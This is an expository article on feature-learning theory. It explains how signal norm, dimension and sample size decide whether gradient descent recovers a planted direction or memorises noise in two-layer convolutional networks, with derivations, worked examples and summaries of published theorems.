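# Signal, noise and dimension: when gradient descent recovers a planted direction

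## What do signal norm, dimension and sample size measure, and how do they trade off?

Feature learning is the process by which a neural network, during training, comes to respond to the few properties of its inputs that matter for the task. A photograph has millions of pixel values, and most of their variation (lighting, background, sensor noise) is unrelated to whether the picture shows a cat. Real images are too irregular for exact theorems, so theorists build artificial data in which they know the relevant property beforehand. They fix one direction in a high-dimensional space, the planted direction, and generate random inputs whose labels depend only on that direction. They then study whether a standard training method finds the direction and how much data the method needs.

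An input is a vector x of d numbers, where d is the ambient dimension. Each of the n training examples pairs an input x_i with a label y_i, often +1 or −1. The simplest model to train is linear. It has a weight vector w, also of d numbers, and predicts the sign of the inner product ⟨w, x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. This inner product equals the lengths of w and x multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. The model's outputs therefore track the signal when w points along the planted direction, and don't depend on the signal when w is at right angles to that direction.

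Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce a loss function, which measures how badly the model fits the training examples. The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and each step moves the weights against it, w ← w − η∇L(w), where η is the step size. Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient from all n examples at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one or a few examples per step, and one-pass SGD uses each example for only one step.

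### Noise vectors are long and almost perpendicular

Suppose a noise vector ξ has d independent Gaussian coordinates, each with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Its squared length is a sum of d squares, each equal to σ² on average, so its length is about σ√d. Vershynin proves in the textbook *High-Dimensional Probability* (2026) that the length typically differs from σ√d by at most an amount of order σ, however large d is. With σ = 1 and d = 10,000, nearly every noise vector has a length between 98 and 102.

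Independent noise vectors are also nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. The inner product of two such vectors is a sum of d products that are equally likely to be positive or negative, so most of the sum cancels, leaving a typical size of σ²√d. Dividing by the two lengths gives a cosine of about 1/√d. In 10,000 dimensions that is 0.01, or roughly half a degree from a right angle. The same holds for any two unrelated directions, including the random weights at the start of training and the planted direction.

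These facts explain why more data helps. When n noise vectors are almost perpendicular, their squared lengths add as in Pythagoras' theorem, so their sum has length about σ√(nd). A vector that appears identically in all n examples sums to n times itself, so its sum grows like n while the noise grows only like √n.

### Signal-to-noise ratio, overlap and recovery

In the classification models, the recurring part is a signal vector μ, and the signal norm ‖μ‖ is its length. The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d), compares this length with the noise in a single example. A signal of length 3 in 10,000 dimensions with σ = 1 has an SNR of 0.03, although it is three times as long as the noise along any one direction. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) imitates a falling SNR in small photographs by adding increasingly strong noise to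 their high-frequency Fourier components while the subject of each picture stays the same. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) plots recovery thresholds against a different "signal-to-noise ratio", λ, in a model with no signal vector in its inputs, and results in λ do not translate into results in ‖μ‖/(σ√d).

Overlap measures how well training has recovered the planted direction. It is the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and that direction, about 1/√d at a random start and 1 when the two coincide. *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent on Non-Convex Losses from High-Dimensional Inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) uses the standard definitions of recovery. An estimator achieves weak recovery if, with probability tending to one as the dimension grows, its overlap stays above some fixed positive number. It achieves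 strong recovery if the overlap tends to one. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis* (2026) describes weak recovery as doing "better than random guessing". In high dimensions this is a substantial achievement, because a random guess reaches a fixed overlap, say 0.1, with a probability that shrinks exponentially in d. Moving the overlap away from zero is often the most demanding part of training.

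Once the quantities are large, a = O(b) means that a is at most a constant times b, a = Ω(b) means that a is at least a constant times b, and a = Θ(b) means both. For example, 2d and 50d are both Θ(d). A tilde over the letter means that logarithmic factors are also ignored, and a ≪ b means that a/b tends to zero.

### One gradient step, worked through

Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability and let the input be x = yμ + ξ, with noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate. One class forms a cloud around μ and the other a cloud around −μ. Train a linear model from w = 0 with the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y⟨w, x⟩)). At w = 0 the model has the same output for every input, so every example contributes to the gradient with equal weight, and the first step gives

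w ∝ (1/n) Σ y_i x_i.

The step size changes the length of w but not its direction or any prediction, so we can ignore it. Since y_i² = 1, each term y_i x_i equals μ plus a noise vector, and the average of these terms equals μ plus the average of n noise vectors. The averaged noise has length σ√(nd)/n = σ√(d/n).

The averaged noise is nearly perpendicular to μ, so the squared length of w is about ‖μ‖² + σ²d/n and its inner product with μ is about ‖μ‖². Dividing by the lengths gives

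overlap ≈ ‖μ‖ / √(‖μ‖² + σ²d/n).

For the test error, take a fresh example. The model is right when y⟨w, x⟩ is positive. This quantity has mean ⟨w, μ⟩ ≈ ‖μ‖² and, because of the fresh noise, a standard deviation of σ‖w‖. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below t. Then

test error ≈ Φ(−‖μ‖² / (σ√(‖μ‖² + σ²d/n))).

With d = 10,000, σ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 3, the formulas give these values:

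| Examples n | Length of averaged noise | Overlap | Test error | n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31.6 | 0.09 | 39% | 0.08 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.29 | 19% | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.69 | 2% | 8 |

Even someone who knew μ exactly would err on Φ(−3), or 0.13%, of new examples, because the two clouds touch.

The last column gives the ratio n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d), which determines the error when the averaged noise is longer than the signal. In that case, σ²d/n dominates under the square root, and the number inside Φ is close to −√(n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d)). The error is close to 50% when the ratio is far below one and small when it is well above one. In the example, the ratio reaches one at n = 10,000/81, about 123. Inner products give the same condition. A new example has an inner product of ‖μ‖² with the signal part of w. Its noise has an inner product of size σ²√d with each training noise, and averaging over n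 of them reduces this to σ²√(d/n). The signal term is larger when ‖μ‖² exceeds σ²√(d/n), which is equivalent to the ratio exceeding one.

This means that doubling the dimension requires doubling the sample size, while doubling the signal norm has the same effect as having sixteen times as many examples. With the sample size held constant, ‖μ‖ only has to grow faster than d^(1/4), not the noise length √d. In 10,000 dimensions, d^(1/4) is 10 and √d is 100. SNR alone therefore does not determine whether learning succeeds. All three rows of the table have an SNR of 0.03. If the dimension rises to a million while the SNR and n = 100 stay fixed, the signal norm must rise to 30, and the error falls from 19% to almost zero.

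A classifier can also have low test error without recovering the planted direction well. The overlap reaches 1/√2, an angle of 45 degrees, when the signal and the averaged noise have equal length, at n = σ²d/‖μ‖². In the example that takes 1,111 examples, nine times as many as the crossover in test error. The gap grows with signal strength. With ‖μ‖ = 10 and only 10 examples, the overlap is 0.30, about the same as in the table's middle row, but the error is 0.1%. Papers that measure test error and papers that measure overlap can therefore report different thresholds for the same data.

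Training accuracy does not reveal the test error, because the average includes each training example's own noise vector, which adds σ²d/n to that example's output. At n = 100, a training example gets about 9 from the signal and 100 from its own noise, with fluctuations of around 10. The model therefore labels all 100 training examples correctly but still misclassifies a fifth of new ones.

More computation improves little on one gradient step of a linear model. Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture*, studied the same two clouds with n/d fixed and proved that plain averaging attains the lowest test error any method can reach from the data. (When one class is larger than the other, the model also needs a well-chosen constant offset.) Ndaoud (2018), in *Sharp Optimal Recovery in the Two Component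 Gaussian Mixture Model*, derived the same expression inside Φ for the problem of sorting n points into the two clouds without any labels. The error there is almost the same as for a classifier that knows all the other labels, so the difficulty lies in estimating the direction of μ, and missing labels hardly add to it.

Further training does not move the threshold either. In *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021) studied the limit of gradient descent on the logistic loss. When d is much larger than n, a linear model can separate the training data perfectly, and gradient descent with small steps converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest gap between the classes. For σ = 1, they bounded its test error above by exp(−C·n‖μ‖⁴/(n‖μ‖² + d)), where C is a constant, and proved a lower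 bound of the same form. The fraction is the square of the number inside Φ above. An earlier upper bound by Chatterji and Long had only ‖μ‖⁴/d in the exponent, so it did not improve with more examples. Cao, Gu and Belkin added the factor n expected from averaging, though their proof requires d to be at least of order n².

### Two ways to plant a direction

Most work on neural networks in this area uses one of two data models. One is the signal-plus-noise classification model, which separates the signal and noise that the worked example added together. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) analyses a version in which each input consists of two patches of d numbers. One patch is yμ, the signal with the sign of the label. The other is a noise vector ξ, unrelated to the label and, for convenience, exactly perpendicular to μ. Either patch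 may hold the signal. The model is a simplified version of an image in which one region shows the object and another shows background. Huang and colleagues (2025) still use it and note that the results extend to more than two patches.

Because the signal and noise are in separate patches, a classifier that has learned μ makes no mistakes, so any test error reflects a failure of learning. When d exceeds n, a classifier can also fit every training label from the noise patches alone, since each ξ_i points in its own direction and so identifies its example. Such a classifier is perfect on the training set but guesses at random on new data. A network can partly learn the signal and partly fit the noise during training, and the next section examines which grows faster.

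The single-index model plants the direction in the labels. The inputs are Gaussian noise with the same distribution in every direction, and the label depends on x only through its projection onto a unit vector θ*: y = g(⟨x, θ*⟩), possibly with added noise, where g is called the link function. With g(z) = sign(z) the model describes yes/no labels that flip across a plane, and with g(z) = z² it is phase retrieval, the recovery of a signal from measurements that have lost their sign. The inputs alone contain no information about θ*. The model also has no signal norm to vary, only d, n and the shape of g.

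*Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) shows that averaging also works in this model. The expected value of y·x is cθ*, where c is the average slope of the link function over Gaussian inputs, so the average (1/n) Σ y_i x_i points along θ* plus noise. Its squared error relative to the signal is of order d/n, so n ≫ d examples suffice for an accurate estimate. For sign labels, c is √(2/π), about 0.8, and the overlap is c/√(c² + d/n), the same formula as in the worked example with 0.8 in place of ‖μ‖/σ. Ten thousand examples in 10,000 dimensions give an overlap of about 0.62. If a tenth of the labels flip at random, c is multiplied by 0.8 and the overlap drops to 0.54.

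So a paper that requires n ≫ d need not conflict with one that reports success with n far below d. A longer μ can make up for having fewer examples in the classification model, but nothing can in the single-index model.

The method fails when the average slope is zero. For g(z) = z², the inputs x and −x have the same label, so their contributions cancel and the average gives no information about θ*, however many examples it includes. Bruna and Hsu note that a matrix of second-order averages, Σ y_i(x_i x_iᵀ − I), still reveals the direction with a number of samples proportional to d. For g(z) = z³ − 3z, the second-order averages fail too. The information exponent, defined in a later section, is the lowest order at which such averages reveal θ*.

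### Three ways to let the numbers grow

Theorems in this field describe limits, and researchers choose how n and d go to infinity together based on what they want to learn. Results under the three common choices can look incompatible even for identical data.

Work on memorisation assumes that d is much larger than n. The training noise vectors are then nearly perpendicular to each other, so the network can always fit the training set, and the only open question is whether the fit relies on the signal. The inner product of a noise vector with itself is roughly σ²d, while its inner products with n others would total roughly nσ²√d if they all had the same sign. The first is larger when d > n², and Huang and colleagues assume d of at least that order. The 2022 theorem of Cao and colleagues requires a much larger d, at least of order m⁴n⁴ for a cubic activation function and a network whose two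 halves have m neurons each. With 100 examples and m = 10, that is 10¹² dimensions, before constants and logarithms. This bound reflects the limits of the proof and does not estimate where the behaviour begins.

Researchers studying one-pass SGD let n grow as d^a and look for the smallest exponent a at which recovery happens. This scaling separates easy problems from hopeless ones in high dimension, but it ignores constant factors. In the worked example with ‖μ‖ = σ, the overlap is close to d^((a−1)/2) when a is below one and tends to one when a is above one, so the critical exponent is one. In the setting Ben Arous and colleagues study, the critical exponent depends on the information exponent and is well above one for harder link functions.

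The proportional regime, in which n and d grow with n/d fixed at δ, shows what happens at the edge where the power-law description jumps. With ‖μ‖ = σ, the averaging formula becomes 1/√(1 + 1/δ), a smooth curve with no threshold. Weak recovery occurs at every positive δ, and strong recovery only as δ goes to infinity. At δ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = σ = 1, the test error is 24%, against 16% for a classifier that knows μ. Other problems do have a sharp threshold in δ, and then the constants matter. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, consider phase retrieval without noise, where the best known efficient algorithms achieve weak recovery from n = d/2 samples upward. For a single neuron trained by full-batch gradient descent from a random start, they predict a threshold of about 6d, and their simulations agree. The power-law description does not capture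 this twelvefold difference because both thresholds are of order d.

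## When does a network learn the signal, and when does it memorise the noise?

In the two-patch data of the previous section, a network can fit the training labels from the signal patches yμ, from the noise patches ξ, or from both, and we cannot tell which from the training loss. The outcome depends on which part of the weights grows first. Cao and colleagues found a way to follow that growth step by step, and later papers on this data model have reused it.

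### The network and its coefficients

Their network has two layers and is convolutional, which here means that it applies the same weight vectors, called filters, to both patches. It has m positive filters, which add to the output, and m negative filters, which subtract from it. A filter w responds to a patch p with h(⟨w, p⟩), where h(z) = max(0, z)^q is the activation function and q is a fixed number above 2. The response is zero when the inner product is negative, and it grows faster than proportionally when the inner product is positive. The output is the average over the positive filters minus the average over the negative ones:

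f(x) = (1/m) Σ₊ [h(⟨w, yμ⟩) + h(⟨w, ξ⟩)] − (1/m) Σ₋ [h(⟨w, yμ⟩) + h(⟨w, ξ⟩)].

Training changes only the filters, while the output weights stay at +1/m and −1/m. Each filter entry starts as an independent Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ₀, which is small enough that the output is close to zero for all inputs. Full-batch gradient descent then minimises the logistic loss.

The gradient for any filter is a weighted sum of μ and the training noises ξ₁, …, ξ_n, because the training patches contain no other vectors. A positive filter therefore always has the form

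w = w₀ + γ·μ/‖μ‖² + Σ ρ_i·ξ_i/‖ξ_i‖²,

where w₀ is its random start. For a negative filter the γ term carries a minus sign. This is the signal-noise decomposition, with one coefficient γ for the signal and one coefficient ρ_i for each training example. Dividing by the squared lengths gives the coefficients a direct meaning. The noise is perpendicular to μ, so γ is exactly the change in ⟨w, μ⟩ since the start. Likewise ρ_i is approximately the change in ⟨w, ξ_i⟩. The small error comes from the overlaps between different training noises and is at most of order n/√d, up to logarithms.

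Write g_i = 1/(1 + exp(y_i f(x_i))) for the steepness of the loss at example i. It equals 1/2 when the output is zero and tends to 0 as the network fits the example with a growing margin. One step of gradient descent changes the coefficients as follows:

γ ← γ + (η/(nm))·‖μ‖²·Σ_i g_i h′(⟨w, y_iμ⟩)

ρ_i ← ρ_i ± (η/(nm))·‖ξ_i‖²·g_i h′(⟨w, ξ_i⟩)

The sign is plus when the label matches the filter (y_i = +1 for a positive filter, y_i = −1 for a negative one) and minus otherwise. The factors are never negative, so γ and the matching ρ_i never decrease. A mismatched ρ_i can only fall, but it does not fall far, because its updates stop once ⟨w, ξ_i⟩ is negative, where h′ is zero. The coefficients each move in only one direction, which makes them easier to control than the inner products, which can go up and down during training.

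### The race between γ and ρ

In the linear model of the previous section, every example had equal weight in the first gradient step, but in the network the weight depends on the filter's current response, because h′(z) = q·z^(q−1) for positive z. A filter that already responds a little to a direction therefore grows faster along it than a filter that responds less.

Take a positive filter whose starting inner product with the signal, a = ⟨w, μ⟩, happens to be positive. The examples with y = +1, about half of the total, all show it the same patch μ. Each contributes with g ≈ 1/2, so one step gives

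a ← a + (ηq‖μ‖²/(4m))·a^(q−1).

The number of examples has dropped out, since n/2 equal contributions cancel the 1/n of the average. Now take the same filter's inner product b = ⟨w, ξ_i⟩ with the noise of one example from its own class, and suppose that b also starts positive. Only example i contributes noticeably, because the other noises are almost perpendicular to ξ_i, so the 1/n remains:

b ← b + (ηqσ²d/(2nm))·b^(q−1).

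Both rules have the form "add c times the current value to the power q−1". For small steps the solution is a(t) = a₀·(1 − t/T)^(−1/(q−2)), with T = 1/((q−2)·c·a₀^(q−2)). The value stays near its start for most of the time and then shoots up as t approaches T, which we can call the escape time. The starting values are about σ₀‖μ‖ for the signal and σ₀σ√d for the noise. Putting them in gives

T_signal = 4m / (q(q−2)·η·σ₀^(q−2)·‖μ‖^q)

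T_noise = 2nm / (q(q−2)·η·σ₀^(q−2)·(σ√d)^q)

T_noise / T_signal = (n/2)·SNR^q.

Each length enters to the power q. Two of those powers come from the squared length in the update rule, and the other q−2 come from the starting response, which is larger for a longer vector. The step size, the width m and the starting scale σ₀ cancel in the ratio, so they change how long training takes but not which coefficient escapes first. The factor 1/2 appears because only one class contributes to the growth of a given filter along μ.

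Suppose SNR = 0.1 and q = 3, so n·SNR³ equals n/1,000. The noise is ten times as long as the signal, so the network's initial responses to it are ten times as large. At n = 100, the noise coefficients escape in a twentieth of the time the signal would need. At n = 1,000, they still escape first, in half the signal's time. The signal escapes first once n passes 2,000, and at n = 10,000 it needs a fifth of the noise's time. Learning the signal therefore requires n well above 1,000.

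At a fixed noise level, the condition for q = 3 requires n to grow like d^(3/2)/‖μ‖³. Doubling the dimension multiplies the required sample size by about 2.8, and doubling the signal norm divides it by eight. In the linear model, the corresponding factors were two and sixteen.

The calculation ignores random variation in the starting values. There are m filters of each sign and n noise vectors, and the largest of many random starting values exceeds a typical one by a factor that grows like the square root of the logarithm of their number. A larger starting value shortens the escape time, so the proofs have to allow for the most favourable start for either the signal or the noise and an unfavourable start for the other. This is one source of the logarithmic factors in the theorems.

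### Why the slower coefficient stays at its starting size

When the faster coefficient escapes, the slower one has hardly moved. In the solution above with q = 3, a coefficient grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s) after a fraction s of its escape time. In the n = 10,000 case, the noise responses have grown by 25% when the signal escapes. In the n = 100 case, the signal responses have grown by 5% when the noise escapes.

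Gradient descent must then run for a long time to reach a very small training loss, and the slower coefficient could in principle catch up. Cao and colleagues therefore split the proof into two stages.

The first stage lasts until some coefficient reaches order one. Until then the outputs are bounded, so every g_i lies between two positive constants. Replacing the g_i by these constants lets each coefficient grow independently of the others, by rules like those above. The proof shows that, for each sign, γ reaches 2 in some filter by a time T₁, while every noise coefficient stays below σ₀σ√d/2 until at least 2T₁.

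In the second stage the g_i shrink, since the network now fits the examples. The proof no longer follows the individual coefficients at first. It picks a reference set of weights W*, equal to the random start plus a large multiple of μ in every filter, and shows that each step brings the weights closer to it:

‖W − W*‖² decreases by at least η·((2q−1)·L − ε),

where L is the current training loss and ε is the target. The inequality relies on the fact that multiplying all the weights by a number c multiplies the output by c^q, which ties the gradient of f to f itself. At the start of the second stage the distance to W* is at most of order m^(3/2)/‖μ‖, up to logarithms. A squared distance cannot fall below zero, so the loss must drop below ε at some step within about m³/(ηε‖μ‖²) steps.

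The same inequality bounds the sum of all training losses over the second stage by about m³/(η‖μ‖²). Since g_i is never larger than the loss on example i, the bound also limits how much the noise coefficients can still grow. If the noise responses have size b, their further growth is at most of order m²·SNR^(−2)·b^(q−1), which is smaller than b when m²·SNR^(−2)·b^(q−2) is below one.

The condition holds if σ₀ is small enough, because b is about σ₀σ√d and SNR^(−2) is at most about n^(2/q) in the benign regime. For q = 3, m = 10 and n = 1,000, the starting responses must be below about 1/10,000. However, both escape times are proportional to 1/σ₀ at q = 3, so reducing the starting scale tenfold makes the first stage ten times as long.

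If the noise escapes first, the same argument applies with the roles of signal and noise swapped. The reference weights then contain the training noises in place of μ.

### The two theorems

Cao and colleagues prove their two results for the same network under the same assumptions, except for the condition on n·SNR^q. Each result holds with probability at least 1 − 1/d.

Benign overfitting occurs if n·SNR^q is at least of order one, up to logarithmic factors. At some step within the limit given by the theorem, the training loss is then at most ε and the test loss is at most 6ε + exp(−n²). At least one filter of each sign has γ of order one, and all noise coefficients remain of order σ₀σ√d.

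If 1/(n·SNR^q) is at least of order one, again up to logarithms, gradient descent also reaches a training loss of ε, but the overfitting is harmful because the test loss stays above a constant. For each training example, some filter memorises the noise with a coefficient of order one, while every γ stays at most of order σ₀‖μ‖.

The form of the first bound comes from comparing a new example with a training example whose loss is no larger than the average. The two have the same signal patch up to its sign, and the filters respond only weakly to any noise, so the outputs differ by at most 1. This difference can multiply the loss by about e, and converting between the logistic loss and an exponential one adds another factor of two. The product, 2e, is about 5.4, which the authors round up to 6. The term exp(−n²) covers the rare new examples whose noise produces an unusually large response.

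In the harmful regime, the noise in a new example is almost perpendicular to everything the filters have memorised, so the output is below 1 with probability at least one half. An output of 1 in favour of the correct label gives a loss of log(1 + 1/e), about 0.31. The average loss is therefore at least about 0.16, and the proof uses 0.1 as the lower bound. This bound holds at every step within the theorem's time limit, so stopping training early does not avoid it. Cao and colleagues state the result for the loss, not the error rate. A classifier that labelled every new example correctly, always with an output of 1, would also have a loss of 0.31, so the bound alone does not show that the network misclassifies new examples.

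### Squared activation

Huang and colleagues analysed the same network with q = 2, the squared activation max(0, z)². They expected it to imitate training both layers of a network with the ordinary ReLU activation, max(0, z), because in both cases the output scales with the square of the weights. Their paper is mainly about a training method that flips labels at random, but they first establish how plain gradient descent behaves.

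With q = 2 the growth rules become proportional, and the coefficients grow exponentially:

a ← a·(1 + η‖μ‖²/(2m))

b ← b·(1 + ησ²d/(nm))

The ratio of the two growth rates is (n/2)·SNR², so the boundary lies at n·SNR² of order one. This matches the general formula with q = 2, but growth is now exponential, so the slower coefficient also moves away from its starting value while the faster one grows. Suppose the noise response starts at 1/10,000 and its growth rate is ten times that of the signal response. By the time the noise response reaches one, it has grown by a factor of 10⁴ and the signal response by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5. With q = 3 and a tenfold difference in escape times, the slower coefficient would have grown by only 11%.

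Here, a smaller start also leaves more time for the gap between the two coefficients to widen, because both grow multiplicatively from their initial values. It adds little training time, since the time to reach order one depends on σ₀ only through a logarithm.

The theorem for plain gradient descent assumes that SNR is at most of order 1/√n, up to logarithms. Training then drives the training loss below any ε, while the test error stays at 0.24 or more. Test error here is the share of misclassified examples, so for squared activation this bound closes the gap between loss and error rate left open for q > 2. Huang and colleagues also assume that d is at least of order n‖μ‖²/σ², or equivalently that n·SNR² is at most of order one, so their analysis does not cover the regime where plain gradient descent should succeed.

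Their simulations trained networks on 100 to 700 examples with SNR from 0.03 to 0.10, so n·SNR² ran from 0.09 to 7, covering both sides of the threshold. Plain gradient descent failed to generalise where SNR was of order 1/√n or below, as the theorem predicts.

A single run near the boundary used 200 examples in 2,000 dimensions, with a signal of length 2 and a noise variance of 0.25, so the SNR was 0.09 and n·SNR² was 1.6. Plain gradient descent brought the training loss close to zero, but the noise coefficients ended far above the signal coefficients and the test accuracy was poor. This is consistent with the growth rules above. The signal's growth rate is half of 1.6, or 0.8, times the noise's, and the noise responses also start eleven times as large as the signal responses.

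The table gives the sample size at which n·SNR^q equals one. The second row uses the example from the previous section, a signal of length 3 in 10,000 dimensions with σ = 1.

| SNR | q = 2 | q = 3 | q = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.03 | 1,100 | 37,000 | 1.2 million |

Whenever the signal is shorter than the noise, a higher power makes the task harder, because it amplifies differences between starting responses and the response to the noise starts out larger.

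### Which assumptions matter

Some of the 2022 assumptions limit what the result covers, but the requirement that noise be exactly perpendicular to the signal mostly simplifies the proof. If the noise vectors were ordinary Gaussians, each would overlap slightly with μ. The memorised noise vectors would then change a filter's response to μ by about SNR·√(n/d), which is negligible when d is much larger than n.

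The opposite leak is more serious. A filter that has learned μ with γ = 1 would respond to the noise in a new example with a value of about σ/‖μ‖, so ‖μ‖ has to be larger than σ, the size of the noise along a single direction. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) drops the perpendicularity assumption and instead requires ‖μ‖² to exceed σ² by a logarithmic factor.

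Cao and colleagues require d to be of order n⁴m⁴ for q = 3, which is far more restrictive. At that dimension, with 1,000 examples and ten filters of each sign, a signal with an SNR of 0.1 would be ten million times as long as the noise along one direction.

The requirement on the dimension comes from the conditions on the starting scale, not from the race between signal and noise itself. The starting responses must be at least of order n/√d, so that the accumulated overlaps between training noises do not outweigh them. They must also be at most of order 1/(m²n), mainly to keep the slower coefficient small in the second stage. Both conditions can hold only if n/√d is below 1/(m²n), which rearranges to d > n⁴m⁴.

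Kou and colleagues reduced the required dimension to about n², or a million for 1,000 examples, and removed the polynomial cap on the width. Their theorem is for the ReLU activation, which has a different threshold, n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d), so it does not replace the theorem for q > 2.

The 2022 proof follows only the leading filter for each direction. It relies on that filter outgrowing the rest, which happens when q > 2 because filters with larger responses grow faster. Active ReLU filters all grow at the same speed, so Kou and colleagues instead tracked the ratio of the signal coefficient to the sum of the noise coefficients in every filter, and showed that its order of magnitude stays constant throughout training.

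For squared activation, Huang and colleagues need d to be at least of order n⁴. They also list d of order n² among their assumptions, but they require the starting scale σ₀ to lie between n/(σ·d^(3/4)) and 1/(σ√d), and that range is empty unless d is of order n⁴ or larger. This requirement is weaker than the 2022 one only in that it doesn't depend on the width.

The theorems don't settle what happens in a band between the two regimes. Cao and colleagues draw this band as a thin grey strip in their diagram of the transition. It is thin on the scale of powers of n and d, where the two conditions differ only by logarithms and constants, but wide for concrete numbers. With q = 3, m = 10, n = 1,000 and a failure probability of 1%, the theorems, using the explicit factors in the appendix, guarantee benign overfitting only when n·SNR³ exceeds about 260,000, and harmful overfitting only when it is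 below about 1/900. These thresholds, which leave out an unspecified constant and a further logarithm of the starting scale, are a factor of about 600 apart in SNR.

The band comes from loose estimates in the proof, and simulations suggest that the transition is much sharper. Cao and colleagues trained the network with q = 3 and m = 10 in 400 dimensions, on up to 100 examples and with SNR between 0 and 1. Every run reached a training loss below 0.05. The test loss fell as either n or SNR increased, with a clear boundary between high and low values. These runs are far outside the proof's assumptions, since n⁴m⁴ is 10¹² for the largest of them and the dimension is only 400.

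The starting weights were also much larger than the theorem allows. The experiments used PyTorch's default initialisation, which gives the weights of a filter with d inputs a standard deviation of 1/√(3d), so its responses to the noise are about 0.6. The theorem would require about 1/10,000 at n = 100. The transition therefore appears under much weaker conditions than the proof needs. However, the paper reports no estimate of the exponent from these runs, so they are better evidence that a boundary exists than that it lies at n·SNR³.

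In a second experiment, Cao and colleagues used images of handwritten digits. They multiplied each image's pixels by a factor between 0.01 and 0.2, which they call the scaled SNR, and added Gaussian noise to a border five pixels wide. They trained a network with two convolutional layers on 3,000 to 7,500 of these images, and the test loss again showed a transition.

The setting breaks several assumptions, since the network is deeper, its patches overlap, noise and signal mix within patches, and the activation is ReLU. More data and a stronger signal would help under almost any theory, so the result is weak evidence for this mechanism. It does show that a network can fit noisy images almost perfectly and still generalise well or badly, depending on the two quantities in the theorem.

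*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) assumes that a constant fraction of the training labels is wrong and requires d of order n² up to logarithms. It also assumes that n·SNR² stays of constant order, so neither signal learning nor noise memorisation dominates by a growing factor. The two-stage behaviour it describes requires this constant order, whereas the 2022 theorems need either signal learning or noise memorisation to be clearly ahead.

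The small initialisation has been the hardest assumption to remove. Kou and colleagues still require the initial responses to the noise to be below about √(n/d), which is at most 1/√n when d exceeds n². *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025) studies gradient descent with noise added to protect the privacy of individual training records. It uses the same decomposition and also keeps an upper limit on σ₀, which ensures that signal learning stays near its starting size even after the training loss has converged. The authors describe this limit as a sufficient condition that they need for technical reasons, and say it could be relaxed.

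The ratio of the escape times does not contain σ₀, so the boundary at n·SNR^q should not depend on exactly how small the initialisation is. But the derivation needs the initial responses to be well below one. Otherwise some coefficients are of order one from the first step, the g_i differ between examples, and there is no long early period in which small differences in growth can decide the outcome.

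## Why does the threshold depend on the activation function?

The race between signal and noise, with its boundary at n·SNR^q, arises with activation functions that curve upwards. With the ordinary ReLU, max(0, z), the boundary lies at much weaker signals. Kou and colleagues proved this for the same two-patch data and the same network, except that they flip each label with a small probability p in both the training and test data. A network that fits the whole training set must therefore fit some wrong labels, and even a classifier that uses the true μ misclassifies a fraction p of test examples.

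In their theorem, gradient descent brings the training loss below any chosen ε. If n‖μ‖⁴ is at least a large constant times σ⁴d, the test error is at most p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cσ⁴d)). If n‖μ‖⁴ is below a small constant times σ⁴d, the test error is at least p + 0.1. The same ratio, n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d), determined the test error of a linear model that averaged its examples.

The theorem also assumes that d exceeds n‖μ‖²/σ² by a logarithmic factor, so n·SNR² is below one. A network with a squared or cubed activation would memorise the noise throughout that region. The ReLU network also memorises the noise, but in much of the region it still classifies new examples almost as well as possible.

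### Growth at a fixed ratio

The growth rules of the previous section contain the slope of the activation, h′. For ReLU the slope is one whenever the inner product is positive, however large or small that inner product is. A positive filter with ⟨w, μ⟩ > 0 responds to the signal patches of one class, and a filter with ⟨w, μ⟩ < 0 responds to those of the other. Either way about n/2 examples contribute, and with correct labels every contribution raises ⟨w, μ⟩. While the loss still weights all examples by about 1/2, one step changes the coefficients by

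γ ← γ + η‖μ‖²/(4m)

ρ_i ← ρ_i + ησ²d/(2nm),

where the second line applies to training noises that match the filter's sign and to which it already responds. Both coefficients grow in a straight line, and γ/ρ_i stays near (n/2)·SNR². Neither can escape ahead of the other, because neither speeds up as it grows. A filter that responds to ξ_i at the start also goes on responding to it, since ρ_i only increases.

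Training examples with flipped labels push γ down. The signal lowers their margins, so the network fits them more slowly and the loss gives them more weight. With p = 0.1 there are nine correct examples for each flipped one, so γ would start to fall if the flipped ones had more than nine times the weight. Kou and colleagues rule this out for small p by showing that the margins y_i f(x_i) of any two training examples never differ by more than a constant. When one example's margin falls behind, its larger weight makes its own noise coefficients grow faster until the margin catches up. The noise coefficients are large enough to do this because n·SNR² is below one, so the network's output on each training example comes mostly from that example's own noise.

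In a simulation with 20 examples in 100 dimensions and a signal of length 5, the gap between the largest and smallest margin stayed below 6. A gap of 6 would allow the weights to differ by a factor of 400, which is far too much for the argument above to guarantee anything at p = 0.1. The test error still reached 0.1, the best possible value.

### What memorised noise does to a new example

A new example comes with a fresh noise vector ξ. The filter's response to it is a sum over the training noises, Σ ρ_i⟨ξ_i, ξ⟩/‖ξ_i‖². Two noise vectors have a cosine of about 1/√d, so each term is about ρ/√d, where ρ is the common size of the noise coefficients. The n terms have random signs and add up to about ρ√(n/d). This is the interference that memorisation causes on new data. The response to the signal is γ, or about ρ·n·SNR². Dividing gives

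signal / interference ≈ n·SNR² / √(n/d) = √(nd)·SNR²,

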